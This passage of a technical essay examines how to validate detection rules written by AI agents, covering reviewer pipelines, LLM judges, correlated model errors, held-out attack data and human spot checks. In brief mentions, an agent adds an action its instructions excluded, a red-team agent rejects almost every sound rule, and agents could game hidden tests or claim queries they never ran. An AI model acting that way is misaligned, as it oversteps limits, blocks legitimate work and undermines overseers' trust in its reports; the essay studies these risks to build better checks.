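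| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | Outside testers work beside the authors and comment on drafts |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | A second engineer or agent on the same team tests the rules |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | A reviewer on the team checks that rules follow its procedures |

Two decades ago, IEEE warned that internal testers can overlook a mistake because they share the assumptions or working environment that hid it from the developers. A circular test, where one AI agent writes both the rule and its tests, has the same problem.

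The right form depends on the stakes. IEEE associates the classical form with software whose failure could kill people or end a mission. *SWE-141*, a page of NASA's software handbook, requires independent testing for human spaceflight and projects costing more than $1 billion, among other projects. The testers can't belong to a company associated with the developer. Even where the stakes are high, deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to reduce independent testing when they should expand it, according to a text from the National Academies Press.

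A security team that adds hundreds of rules a year won't hire an outside company to test each one. It will usually have something like the internal or embedded form, so it has to decide which separations it can achieve among its own agents and staff.

### FORGE, a pipeline with separate reviewers

Mitiga's *Automated Detection Engineering* (2026) describes FORGE, the system this cloud-security company uses to write its detection rules. A planning stage surveys attack techniques and log formats and ranks the gaps in Mitiga's coverage. Many agents then draft one rule each in parallel, and another stage discards duplicates.

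Two reviewer passes follow, the first with a heavier model and the second with a faster one. Both check the draft against Mitiga's written standards, such as how much corroborating evidence a rule needs before it can raise a high-severity alert. A red-team pass then tries to break the rule by listing harmless activity that would set it off. The surviving rules then run on real data from several customers, where they have to fire without producing too many alerts. FORGE submits the rules that pass, with their evidence, as a proposed change to Mitiga's code, and a person reviews it and decides whether to merge it.

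Some early drafts passed reviews by two language models but failed to load when Mitiga tried to run them on real data. The company then added a simple automatic check, which costs almost nothing to run, to confirm that each rule loads before the expensive trial begins.

The reviewers also rejected good rules. In early runs, a reviewer model sometimes put its verdict inside a paragraph of friendly text, and the program that read the verdicts treated this as a failure. The first red-team agent was a bigger obstacle because it rejected almost everything. Almost every useful rule raises some false alarms and can be evaded somehow, so an agent that looks for a flaw will usually find one.

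Mitiga rebuilt the red-team agent to estimate how serious each risk is and suggest a specific way to tighten the rule. The agent now passes most rules on with a caveat visible to the human reviewer, and rejects only those it considers hopeless. Mitiga also stopped discarding rejected drafts. A cheaper model now rewrites them within a limited number of attempts. It is told which standards the draft already meets so that it doesn't break one part while fixing another. Mitiga credits this with its largest gain in quality.

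Both changes let more rules pass review, but Mitiga gives no figures showing whether the rules improved or the standard for passing dropped. Rewriting a draft until a reviewer accepts it may fix the fault or only remove the feature that the reviewer noticed. The caveats also leave more for the person at the end of the process to judge.

Mitiga says it has shipped more than 1,000 validated rules in several months. That figure measures output, but Mitiga's post doesn't show how many rules turned out to be wrong, what share of their alerts were real attacks, how many attacks they missed, or how many rules the human reviewers rejected. Mitiga records why each draft passed or failed and at which stage, so it could probably publish some of these numbers.

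The trial on customer data is the most independent part of FORGE, because no agent in the pipeline wrote those records. A similar trial on Windows logs would probably expose the faulty `forfiles` rule. If 200 servers on a network run the utility every night, a rule that never fires on it must contain a mistake.

But a rule that fires in such a trial may be firing only on harmless activity, so the trial is weak evidence of recall. The trial can also count against a sound rule, which should not fire if no customer has suffered the attack and no harmless activity resembles it. Mitiga acknowledges the gap and plans to add a stage that safely reproduces each attack and confirms that the rule fires. This work was still in progress in August 2026.

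Until then, FORGE has outside evidence about log formats and ordinary activity, but depends on its models and human reviewers for what the attack looks like. Its reviewer passes resemble IEEE's embedded form because they mainly check that rules meet the company's standards. FORGE also logs lessons about each vendor's products and feeds them into later runs, so a false lesson could affect every later rule for that vendor.

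### A judge that only reads the rule

AutoSigma, the Sigma generator from August 2026, relies much more heavily on a model's judgment. One model adapts an existing Sigma rule to the attack described in a threat report. A second model checks whether the draft detects the described behaviour, whether its logic and field names make sense, and whether its format is correct. It returns a score and suggestions, and the first model revises the draft. This repeats until the second model approves the rule. In one or two cases the loop never ended, so the researchers capped it at five rounds.

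In the design described in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, the rule's author and the judge have different roles but can be the same underlying model. The judge also sees the finished rule.

The judge improved the results. On five reports about one hacking group, an OpenAI model produced 108 valid rules out of 124 without the judge and 124 out of 124 with it. A small model running locally went from 71 to 108 valid rules out of 141. However, the evaluation counts a rule as valid if sigma-cli, the standard Sigma converter, can turn it into a SIEM query. According to one passage, a valid rule should also detect at least one relevant malicious event, but the metric measures only conversion.

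The faulty `forfiles` rule would convert without error, so a score of 100% is possible with zero recall. The converter could also have identified the invalid drafts without a second model, much as Mitiga's loading check does. A judge model with good knowledge of Sysmon might catch the missing path in `Image`, which a converter never would, but these figures don't show how often that happens. The researchers say the judge isn't meant to deal with hallucinations, the false details that language models generate. For those they rely on specially trained models and a low temperature setting, which makes a model's output less random, though the model can still repeat a false claim consistently.

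*Building Scalable Detection-as-Code Pipelines with Agentic Validation and Refinement* (Opel, 2025) proposes instead that the models convert rules and work out variants of an attack. Atomic Red Team runs the simulations, and the rules run as queries in Splunk to count how many attacks they catch and miss. The models still influence which attacks the pipeline tries, but they don't determine whether the rule matched.

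### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

If the validator has to rely on what a model knows, a natural precaution is to use a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

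On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

Using models from different companies made little difference. After the researchers allowed for other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their shared errors on Helm, and 7 points more on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, and on Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. Expected agreement there was more than 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

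Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, which would make two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake. Multiple-choice questions also allow only a few wrong answers, whereas two models that misremember a log field could write many different values, so the figures can't be applied directly to detection rules.

They do help show what to estimate. A mistake in the rule survives if the validator is wrong about the same thing in the same way. Suppose that a validator using another model is wrong about half of the false assumptions in an author's rules (an invented figure) and makes the identical mistake in 60% of those cases (the Helm average). The validator would then let 30% of the false assumptions through.

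In the earlier example of 1,000 rules, 240 defective rules rested on an assumption that the agent's own tests repeated. With this validator, 72 of them would pass instead of all 240. The same 12 rules with undetected slips would also pass, so 84 of the 784 passing rules would be defective, or about 11%, compared with 26% with the agent's own tests and 8% with fully independent ones. A second model is well worth having under these assumptions, one of which is that it never rejects a good rule by mistake.

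Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. A judge model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. It underestimated stronger models because it couldn't recognise correct answers that it couldn't produce itself. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against correct answers before trusting the scores.

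A model may also write tests that suit its own work. In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to write test sentences in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the sentences into English, and the researchers ranked the results from first to third. They measured self-bias as the difference between a model's rank on its own benchmark and its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks.

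Models that both wrote the test sentences and judged the translations ranked themselves 0.26 to 0.55 of a rank higher than the others ranked them, averaged over four languages. Using an outside scoring program as the judge reduced this bias but didn't remove it, because each model still gained 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank from having written the sentences.

Part of the reason may be that a model avoids sentences it can't translate. When the models wrote each test sentence together with its English translation, the sentences were easier than those written alone. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7, although the other two models' scores fell only slightly. An agent that writes a rule and its test events together could similarly favour events that the rule handles well, even if a SIEM decides whether they match. The translation results come from languages in which the models write repetitively,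 and Xu and colleagues found less bias when the models wrote in English. More varied test sentences also reduced the bias.

Other researchers looked for self-preference in code and found none in the four open models they tested (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026, *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*). They had each model write C programs for 100 small tasks. For 89 of the tasks, all four models' programs compiled. Each model then judged whether each of these 356 programs was correct, without knowing which model had written it.

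The four models were still poor judges. Gemma 7B approved almost every program, and the smaller Llama 3 model rejected almost every one. The best of the four, Llama 3 70B, was right about 64 to 67% of the time, while approving everything would have been right for 56% of the programs. Yet given a failed test, the same model repaired 59% of the incorrect programs. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would surely do better, but the finding shows why a lack of favouritism isn't enough, since a judge that approves everything is also impartial.

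A team can check for this before relying on a validator. It can submit some rules it knows are sound and some it knows are faulty, such as the `forfiles` rule with the bare name, then count how many sound rules the validator rejects and how many faulty ones it accepts. This check would have revealed the problem with Mitiga's first red-team agent, and would show whether the rebuilt one is now too lenient.

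### The case for testing within one programme

The Detection Engineering AI Maturity Framework appears to recommend the opposite of separation. Under the framework, a team can safely let AI write rules on its own only if "the same AI program" can generate and run tests that catch its own bad outputs. Rule writing and testing should advance together. At the highest level, agents estimate false alarms on the full historical logs, design attack emulations and block any rule that fails. Each failure becomes a new test of the AI system.

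There is a good practical argument for keeping the testers inside the team. If agents can draft fifty rules a day and an outside tester can examine five, the team must either leave most rules untested or make the agents wait. Inside testers also know the team's logs and systems, which IEEE lists as the main benefit of the internal form. And the team can use the failures they find to improve the next rule within hours.

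The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The framework also refers to "the human-authored portion of the program", so it evidently means a team's whole detection effort, not a single agent. Using separate agents within that effort would satisfy the framework.

Two agents that use the same model, read the same summary and edit the same folder of tests formally meet the framework's condition, but they may share assumptions and could still pass the faulty `forfiles` rule. Most of the technical objection disappears if the validator works from different information, controls the tests and gets its log records from an executed attack.

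Managerial and financial independence remain weak because the same team decides how many false alarms to accept and how much to spend on laboratory machines. That is a reasonable compromise for most rules. For the few whose failure would cause serious harm, such as a rule that monitors the emergency administrator account, a team could follow IEEE's principle of matching independence to consequences and pay an outside tester.

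### A protocol for a blind validator

Magonia's *A Five Year Retrospective on Detection as Code* warns that people sometimes build a test to match the rule's logic instead of the threat intelligence, and that an analyst who misunderstands the intelligence may build the misunderstanding into the test. Magonia recommends that analysts use test-driven development, which means writing the tests before the rule. But the order alone won't help if one agent writes both, because it may have misread the intelligence before writing either.

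A blind validator never sees the rule before fixing the tests. The protocol has six steps:

1. A person states which behaviour the rule should detect, in terms of what the attacker does. The author and the validator both receive this statement and the original threat report.
2. The validator also receives the log schema (the list of fields and their meanings), a sample record from the same sensor, and the manual for any tool the attacker used. It does not receive the rule, the author's notes or the author's tests.
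3. The validator lists attacks that should trigger an alert, and harmless activity with the most alerts it may cause. It writes scripts to run these on a test machine, and composes records by hand only where nothing can produce them.
4. The validator saves the tests where the author can read the results but can't edit the files. Only then does the author submit the rule.
5. An ordinary program runs the tests and records the outcome.
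6. The author may revise the rule or dispute a test. A dispute needs evidence, such as a real log record, and a person decides it.

The wording of the first step matters because the statement is one thing both agents share. A statement such as "Detect the installation of a service called `PSEXESVC`" would pass the author's likely mistake to the validator, whereas "Detect the use of PsExec to run a program on another computer" leaves the validator free to find the `-r` option in the manual.

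For the `forfiles` rule, a validator with the utility's documentation and a Sysmon record might run the attack three times, with `/c`, with `-c` and from a copy renamed `ff.exe`. It might also run the nightly cleanup command as an example of harmless activity. The original rule misses all three attacks because the real records contain the full path. After the author adds the backslash and `endswith`, the rule catches the first attack but still misses the other two. From those failures, the author could work out the need for the `windash` modifier and the condition on `OriginalFileName` that Rauch and Anhaus use.

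The improved rule also fires on the cleanup command. If the validator allowed no alerts on harmless activity, it would reject a rule that many teams would want, which is the mistake Mitiga made with its first red-team agent. The team should instead decide in advance how many such alerts it can tolerate, so that the author can't raise the limit after seeing the result.

The dispute in the sixth step protects a good rule from a bad test. Suppose the validator has to compose a record by hand, ignores its sample and writes the bare program name in `Image`. The corrected rule then fails the test. The author can show the record that Sysmon wrote on the Windows 7 test machine in 2017 to the person deciding the dispute, who can then see that the test is wrong. Without this step, the author could pass only by putting the original mistake back into the rule.

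No published trial of this full protocol on detection rules seems to exist. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which models that wrote tests from a description exposed more bugs than models that saw the code. The protocol also adds outside information and control of the tests, but some errors would still get through. If neither the report nor the manual mentions a variant, both agents may overlook it. A test machine with more logging than the company's own computers will also make a rule look better than it is.

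Repeated revision also gradually makes the tests less blind. After several rounds of failures, the author can work out much of what the tests contain and fit the rule to them. A team can slow this down by telling the author only which behaviour the rule missed, without showing the record, and by keeping some attacks for a final run, after which the author can't revise the rule.

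## Held-out attack data

Held-out attack data consists of records of attacks that a team keeps back for a final run. A record is held out if someone other than the rule's author produced it and the author could not see or query it while writing the rule. If an agent composes ten events and sets three aside, those three are not held out, because they rest on the same beliefs as the other seven. A record is also not held out if a colleague produces it by running `forfiles` on a real machine but stores it where the agent can search it, because the agent can copy its details into the rule.

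Suppose the colleague's command happened to open the Windows calculator. An agent that reads the record might write a rule requiring both `forfiles` and `calc.exe` on the command line. The rule would fire on that record but miss an attacker who used `forfiles` to start any other program. Testing the rule on a second record that the agent had not seen, in which `forfiles` starts a different program, would reveal the mistake.

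Reading real records can also help the agent. It would learn that Sysmon's `Image` field holds a full path, which would have prevented the error in the earlier `forfiles` example. A team therefore needs some records for the agent to learn from and different ones to test it on.

### One malicious email, one rule

In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025), the email security company Sublime Security published a test of its agent ADÉ on attacks other than the one it started from. ADÉ writes rules that flag suspicious emails for closer inspection by a model or an analyst.

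The researchers chose rules that Sublime's staff had written for a range of attacks. They removed one rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base, gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, and asked it to write a rule. They then ran the human rule and ADÉ's rule on about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days, and used human labels to count correct and incorrect alerts.

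These are six of the 11 pairs for which they report results:

| Attack | Human rule: true / false positives | ADÉ's rule: true / false positives | Human score | ADÉ's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a mismatched reply-to address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Phone scam in a PDF file | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| Fake voicemail notification | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
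| Fake photo share | 231 / 9 | 202 / 0 | 0.913 | 0.963 |
| Phishing through Microsoft Dynamics 365 | 57 / 0 | 56 / 0 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 |

ADÉ's rules were mostly much narrower than the human rules and caught fewer malicious emails in ten of the 11 pairs. Across all pairs, ADÉ's rules had 740 true positives and the human rules had 3,345, though the same email may count under more than one rule. In the fraud case, where the sender's address doesn't match the address that receives replies, the human rule caught 1,557 emails and ADÉ's caught 35. There were at least 1,557 of these attacks, so the recall of ADÉ's rule was at most 2.2%.

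ADÉ checks each draft rule against the email it started from. A rule that catches 35 attacks and one that catches 1,557 can both pass that check, so only tests on other emails can show the difference.

Bertiger and colleagues say the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human authors had a large collection of attacks and meant to catch a general behaviour, while ADÉ had one message. The test shows what can happen when an agent generalises from one example, but not how broad a rule ADÉ could write from twenty. An agent that works from a single threat report is in much the same position as ADÉ was in this test.

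Two published rules for detecting malicious code hidden in an attached image file show how a rule becomes narrow. The human-written rule looks for any of a list of suspicious strings in the file. ADÉ's rule looks for similar strings but also requires the attachment to contain the recipient's email address. Filar and Bertiger (2025) present this as a sign that the agent understands attackers, who often personalise fake login pages. The condition probably does prevent false alarms, but an attacker can easily evade the rule by leaving the address out.

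Sublime also grades how easily an attacker could evade a rule, using a formula that adds points for behavioural conditions and subtracts them for fixed strings such as domain names. The human voicemail rule scored 71.7 and ADÉ's scored a similar 68.9, although one rule caught about fifty times as many attacks as the other. The formula uses only the rule's text and doesn't involve running the rule on variants of the attack. Bertiger and colleagues plan to add tests on automatically altered attacks.

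### Why six catches outscored 304

ADÉ's voicemail rule caught 6 malicious emails and scored 0.917, while the human rule caught 304 and scored 0.826. The scoring formula explains this:

```
score = ½ × (true positives / alerts + unique true positives / alerts)
```

A true positive is unique if no other rule in Sublime's collection caught the same email. The human rule raised 344 alerts, of which 304 were true positives and 264 were unique. Its score is the average of 304/344 (0.884) and 264/344 (0.767). ADÉ's rule raised 6 alerts, all on malicious emails, and 5 were unique. Its score is the average of 6/6 (1) and 5/6 (0.833).

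Both terms are shares of the rule's own alerts, so the attacks that a rule misses do not affect its score. A rule that raised one alert in two weeks would score a perfect 1.000 if the email it flagged was malicious and no other rule had caught it.

Catching more attacks can lower a rule's score. If someone broadened ADÉ's voicemail rule to catch another 94 malicious emails, all of which other rules also caught, its precision would stay at 100%, but only 5 of its 100 alerts would be unique, and its score would fall from 0.917 to 0.525. Similarly, ADÉ's Coinbase rule caught 116 malicious emails against 33 for the human rule, and 75 unique ones against 31, but it scored lower because it also raised 16 false alarms and more of its catches overlapped with other rules.

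The formula is suited to deciding whether to add a rule to a large existing collection. A narrow rule that catches five new attacks with no false alarms is worth adding. A team can't use the formula to determine whether the agent's rule could replace the human one.

Sublime deliberately left out recall. Missed attacks are usually hard to count, and Bertiger and colleagues point out that they also never told ADÉ what its rule should catch. But they could have measured recall partially, as the share of the human rule's true positives that ADÉ's rule also caught. For voicemail emails, that share is at most 6/304, or 2%. The exact figure is unknown because the published counts don't show how many true positives the two rules shared.

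Filar and Bertiger describe ADÉ's rules as having near-perfect precision. Ten of the 11 rules raised no false alarms, and the other raised 16. With all the pairs combined, precision was about 98% for both sets of rules, so ADÉ's advantage in precision depends on whether one averages over rules or over alerts.

The 45,000 test emails may also not have been held out. While writing a rule, ADÉ searches Sublime's historical email, and other agents analyse the matches and report the false alarms to it. Bertiger and colleagues do not say that they excluded the test emails from this search. If ADÉ could search them, it may have removed false alarms that the test would otherwise have counted, and its precision on new mail would be lower than the test measured. The evidence that its rules are narrow would remain, since seeing the test emails should have helped ADÉ catch more of the attacks among them.

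### CTI-REALM and the logs an agent can query

Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark separates the attack from the agent more clearly. Chakraborty and colleagues based its attacks on 37 public threat reports and detection references. They ran the attacks in isolation, removed identifying details from the logs, and copied the logs into a separate environment. An agent can query this copy but cannot alter it or reach the internet, so it can't pass by editing a record. A program then scores the agent's results against the field patterns described earlier.

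The benchmark has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux machines, 17 on a service that runs software in containers, and 8 on cloud accounts. When it was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.637. The container tasks were between the Linux and cloud tasks in difficulty, with an average score of 0.517 across all 16 model configurations.

The final rule counts for 65% of each score, and steps such as finding the right threat report and log tables count for the other 35%, so these scores are not recall or success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.266 of its 0.637 from those steps.

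Newer systems have scored higher. Microsoft later tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Chakraborty and colleagues now report scores of 0.624 to 0.685 for the top three models, all of them Claude. The earlier 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.562 to 0.712, so some of the gain may be luck. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* claims 72.1% for a system that coordinates several agents. Sakana AI calls this a success rate, but the benchmark gives partial credit, so the figure doesn't mean that 72% of the rules worked. The company reported the result itself and gives no details of the runs.

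In one published run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to detect attackers who schedule a command on Linux by sending it to a utility called `at`. The agent looked up the technique, read threat reports and found an existing Sigma rule for `at`. It then searched the logs, found commands of the form `echo 'command' | at now + 3 minutes`, and identified two other ways `at` had been used. After several revisions, its final query returned ten records.

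The query received an F1 score of 0.35. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number that is high only if both are high:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The published run doesn't include the precision and recall behind this F1 score. One possibility is that 3 of the 10 records were attacks and the logs contained 7 attack records in all, which would give a precision of 30% and a recall of 43%. The answer key may be part of the problem, because its pattern for this task describes commands piped to `at`. The agent's query also covered other uses of the utility, which would count as false positives even if the attacker was responsible for them. The agent still scored 0.552 on the task overall because it had earned nearly full marks for the earlier steps.

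The agent also had to submit a Sigma rule, but the benchmark doesn't run it. GPT-5-Mini reads the rule and grades it, in this case at 0.61. In the abbreviated version that Chakraborty and colleagues print, the Sigma rule requires the program to be `at` and the command line to contain one of three strings, whereas the query accepts either kind of evidence alone. If a shell launched the piped command, the resulting record would match the query but not the Sigma rule, because it would show the shell as the program instead of `at`.

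Chakraborty and colleagues compared the model's grades with human ratings on 20 samples and found a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the model judges a rule much as a person does, but it doesn't show that the rule fires.

Someone other than the agent produced the attack records in CTI-REALM, so they can expose the agent's false beliefs about log formats. But they are not held out, because the agent can search the same records later used to score it. An agent that copied exact command lines from those records into its query could get a high F1 even if the query would miss a different attacker.

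When Chakraborty and colleagues withheld the threat reports from the five best models, the grade for the final detection fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the reports are essential for good detections, but the small drop suggests that the agents got most of what they needed from the task description and the logs. For a new attack, an agent would have the report but might have no logs of the attack.

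The scores therefore probably overestimate performance on unseen attacks. Microsoft could measure this by running each attack again with different commands, file names and accounts, hiding those logs from the agent, and scoring the finished query on them.

### Comparing rules by their text

A team can also hold out a human-written rule and measure how closely an agent's rule resembles it. *RulePilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that writes Splunk rules from plain-language descriptions. The paper compared the agent's output with 1,699 official Splunk rules, using three measures of shared words and phrases that were developed for translations and summaries. The agent scored 20.9% to 107.4% higher than the same language models without its planning and checking steps.

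Textual similarity is poor evidence that a rule works. In the earlier sign-in example, the rule that looked for `failed` differed from the working rule by one word, so it would score high on similarity even though it would never catch an attack. A rule that caught the same attack using different fields would score low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can be misleadingly high for rules that look right but are wrong.

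The RulePilot researchers also ran its rules on logs from 61 small attack tests. They carried out the tests on a Windows 10 virtual machine, collected 229,968 log records, and loaded them into Splunk. RulePilot's rules had an F1 of up to 1.00 and generally beat those GPT-4o wrote alone.

Those logs were held out only if they were not yet in Splunk when RulePilot wrote the rules. The agent runs each draft in a live Splunk system and adjusts its filters if the results don't fit the goal, so if the test records were already there, it had the same advantage as the agents in CTI-REALM. The F1 is better evidence if Wang and colleagues loaded the records afterwards. Either way, a perfect F1 on a set of scripted attacks from one machine doesn't measure how the rule would perform on another script or another company's logs.

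### How a held-out set fails

A held-out set can gradually stop being hidden, probably most often because of repeated testing. The author learns something from each result, even if it is only "pass" or "fail".

In the earlier Bayes example, 300 of 1,000 rules were defective and 20% of those passed one independent test, so 8% of the passing rules were defective. Suppose that an agent may rewrite a rule each time it fails, that the rewriting never fixes the defect, and that each new version has a 20% chance of passing. After five tries, 67% of the defective rules have passed, and 22% of all passing rules are defective. After ten tries, the figure is 28%, close to the 30% before any testing. Real rewrites fix some defects, so the defective share would usually be smaller, but a team that sees only the final pass can't tell whether the rule was fixed or passed by chance.

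Each of ADÉ's 11 rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 to generate, so an agent could make a hundred attempts at one rule for a few hundred dollars.

More detailed feedback makes the held-out set stop working as an independent test sooner. If a test reports how many hidden records matched, an agent can work out what they contain without reading them. Suppose the records include a PsExec service whose name the agent doesn't know. The agent could try rules for names beginning with "a", then "b" and so on until the count changes, then do the same for the second letter.

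A held-out set also becomes a less independent test when people use it to tune an agent. An engineer might try six prompts for the agent, score each one on the held-out attacks, and keep the best. The engineer has then chosen the prompt to fit those attacks, even though no agent has seen them. This is easy to do by accident with CTI-REALM, because all 25 tasks in its smaller set for quick development are also in the full set of 50. A developer who improves an agent on the small set and then reports a score on the full one has already tuned the agent on half of the test.

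Near-duplicates cause a different failure. Attackers send the same email to thousands of people, and one attack on one computer can leave hundreds of similar log records. Suppose a team has 100 malicious emails from each of ten campaigns and randomly splits all 1,000 into two halves. Each half will contain about 50 emails from every campaign. An agent that sees the first half could write a rule listing the ten subject lines. That rule would catch every email in the second half but none from an eleventh campaign with a new subject line.

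Near-duplicates also make a result look more certain than it is. If a rule catches 400 of 500 held-out emails, its recall is 80%, and treating each email as a separate observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 83%. But if the emails come from ten campaigns, and the rule catches all of the emails from eight and none from the other two, the team has only ten independent observations, and the interval for 8 out of 10 is about 44% to 97%. The LimaCharlie trial is the extreme case because it reran the same malware after repairing the rules, counting one observation twice.

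The last way held-out rules can leak is through the model's training data. Sublime publishes the rules that Bertiger and colleagues held out, so the language model may have been trained on them, and removing a rule from ADÉ's knowledge base doesn't remove it from the model. Memorization can't have helped much with the reply-to rule, or ADÉ would have written a broader one. RulePilot's similarity scores are more vulnerable, because Splunk's official rules are also public and a model that had memorized a rule's wording would score higher.

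CTI-REALM now has the same weakness. Anyone can download its logs, reports and answer patterns from Hugging Face, so later models may have trained on the answers. A high score from a model released after March 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on unpublished attacks. Publishing the data also lets other people check Microsoft's results. When the benchmark's software changed in June 2026, for instance, the developers reran GPT-5 on the old and new versions and got scores of 0.565 and 0.549.

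### Splitting, limiting and renewing the data

A team can prevent most of these failures by dividing its attack records into three sets with different access:

| Set | Who can read the records | What the rule's author learns | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Author and validator | Everything | Learning log formats and drafting the rule |
| Checking | Validator only | Which behaviour the rule missed, after each of at most three runs | Revising the rule |
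| Final | Validator only | Nothing until the rule is finished | Producing the figure that the team reports |

The limit of three is based on judgment rather than research. The blind validator described earlier is the natural choice to keep the hidden sets.

Suppose a team has collected fake voicemail emails. It first groups those that probably have the same origin, such as emails with the same template, attachment or web address. If this produces 24 campaigns, the team might assign 12 to practice, 6 to checking and 6 to the final run, keeping each campaign whole. When it isn't sure whether two groups belong to one campaign, it should merge them, because separating them wrongly could put near-copies in different sets. Merging them wrongly only leaves slightly fewer campaigns.

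Computer logs are often better split by attack variant than by machine. For example, all recordings of `forfiles` with `/c` form one group, whichever machine they come from, and recordings of a renamed copy form another. Splitting by machine would test whether the rule works on a new computer, but not whether it catches a new form of the attack.

How the team splits the attack data should depend on the claim it wants to make. To claim that a rule will catch next month's campaigns, the team should put the oldest campaigns in the practice set and the newest in the final set, because a random split would let the rule's author learn from attacks later than those in the test. To claim that a rule catches a technique in all its common forms, the team should keep whole variants of it out of the practice set.

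Logs of harmless activity also need to be split by date. An agent that can search a company's August logs will add exclusions for August's false alarms, so a test on August will show very few. The team can instead let the agent query logs up to the end of August, then count the false alarms in September's logs.

The hidden sets should be in storage that the author's account can't open. An instruction not to look is a weak barrier. LimaCharlie found that Claude added an action to a rule even though its instructions excluded that action. The team should also log the author's queries. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes a test in which models carry out security tasks, including writing detection rules, on a system that contains a staged intrusion. The test records every tool call and its parameters. Elastic uses these records to check whether a model ran the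 queries it claims to have run, but the same kind of log would show whether an author had searched for the test attacks.

Each check on the hidden sets should count towards the limit, including checks by engineers who are comparing prompts or models. If the rule fails the final run and the author repairs it, the repaired rule needs to be tested against new attacks.

The report should count campaigns or variants rather than emails or log records. A perfect result on a small set proves less than it seems to:

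| Held-out campaigns, all caught | Recall that the result supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | At least 61% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | At least 95% |

Each of these figures is the lowest recall at which a rule would still have a 5% chance of catching every campaign. For six campaigns, that is the sixth root of 0.05, or about 0.61. The calculation assumes that future campaigns resemble the ones in the set, but attackers who learn about a rule will try to make theirs different.

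After a final run, the team can move the held-out attacks into the practice set and record new ones to replace them. The rule author can then use the old attacks to write later rules and to check whether an edit has broken an existing rule. The team should also record new attacks when a software update changes the logs, or when it adopts a model that might have trained on the old attacks. If it wants outsiders to check its work, it can publish a set after retiring it.

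Many teams won't have 24 campaigns for one rule. With three recorded variants of an attack, a team might give the agent two and hold out the third. A failure would still show a form of the attack that the rule misses, but a pass would be weak evidence about that rule's recall. If the team does the same for 100 of the agent's rules, the share that miss their held-out variant is a useful estimate of how often the agent writes rules that are too narrow.

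## Human spot checks

Few teams will have held-out attacks for every rule an agent writes. For rules without them, the last safeguard is usually a person who approves each rule before it goes live. When there are too many to review individually, the person can spot-check a sample of the rules together with their test evidence.

### What a reviewer should examine

Suppose a reviewer opens the constructed `forfiles` rule and sees that both tests passed. The rule matches the test event, so the reviewer approves it, even though it will miss every ordinary run of the utility. Reading the rule more carefully would help only if the reviewer remembered that Sysmon writes a full path in `Image`.

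Four questions about the evidence would expose the fault without relying on anyone's memory:

| Question | Where to look | Answer for the `forfiles` rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the test record come from? | The command, machine and date behind the record | The agent composed it |
| Does a real record have the same fields and format? | A record of the same type in the company's own SIEM | No, the real `Image` field holds a full path |
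| Which forms of the attack are absent? | The manual for the attacker's tool, and public attack scripts | `-c` with a hyphen, and a renamed copy of the utility |
| Did anyone observe the harmless events? | The company's logs from an ordinary month | No, the agent invented a single Notepad event |

A note that says "validated on telemetry" doesn't answer the first question, because it could describe composed events, which test only the rule's logic.

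Reviewers can check the format against any Sysmon record of a program starting, such as one for a web browser, because all such records show a full path in `Image`. They don't need a record of the attack. They should fetch the record themselves, since an agent told to attach a real one could make it up.

Software can do part of this comparison. Nebulock, a security company, offers an open-source tool that flags rules with unknown fields, as Velociraptor's converter does. The tool takes its list of known fields from the company's own SIEM. Values are harder to check. In Nebulock's example, a failed login in Splunk has a `Status` field that holds a numeric code and a `status` field that holds the word `failure`. A rule that looks for `Status=failure` passes the field check but never matches anything. Nebulock plans to catch this kind of error in its next release, but for now a person has to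 check the values.

The search for missing variants is open-ended, because a reviewer can't list the ones nobody knows about. But a few minutes with the manual would reveal PsExec's `-r` option. The reviewer doesn't have to test each variant, since listing the untested ones is enough to stop the team from recording the whole technique as covered.

To find the harmless events, the reviewer should search the logs for `forfiles` instead of running the faulty rule, which would return nothing. The search would find the nightly cleanup command, and the team could decide whether to exclude it before correcting the rule.

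### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a share `p` of an agent's rules are defective. If a reviewer picks `n` rules at random, the chance that all of them are sound is `(1 − p)` multiplied by itself `n` times. The 95% upper limit is the defect rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

```
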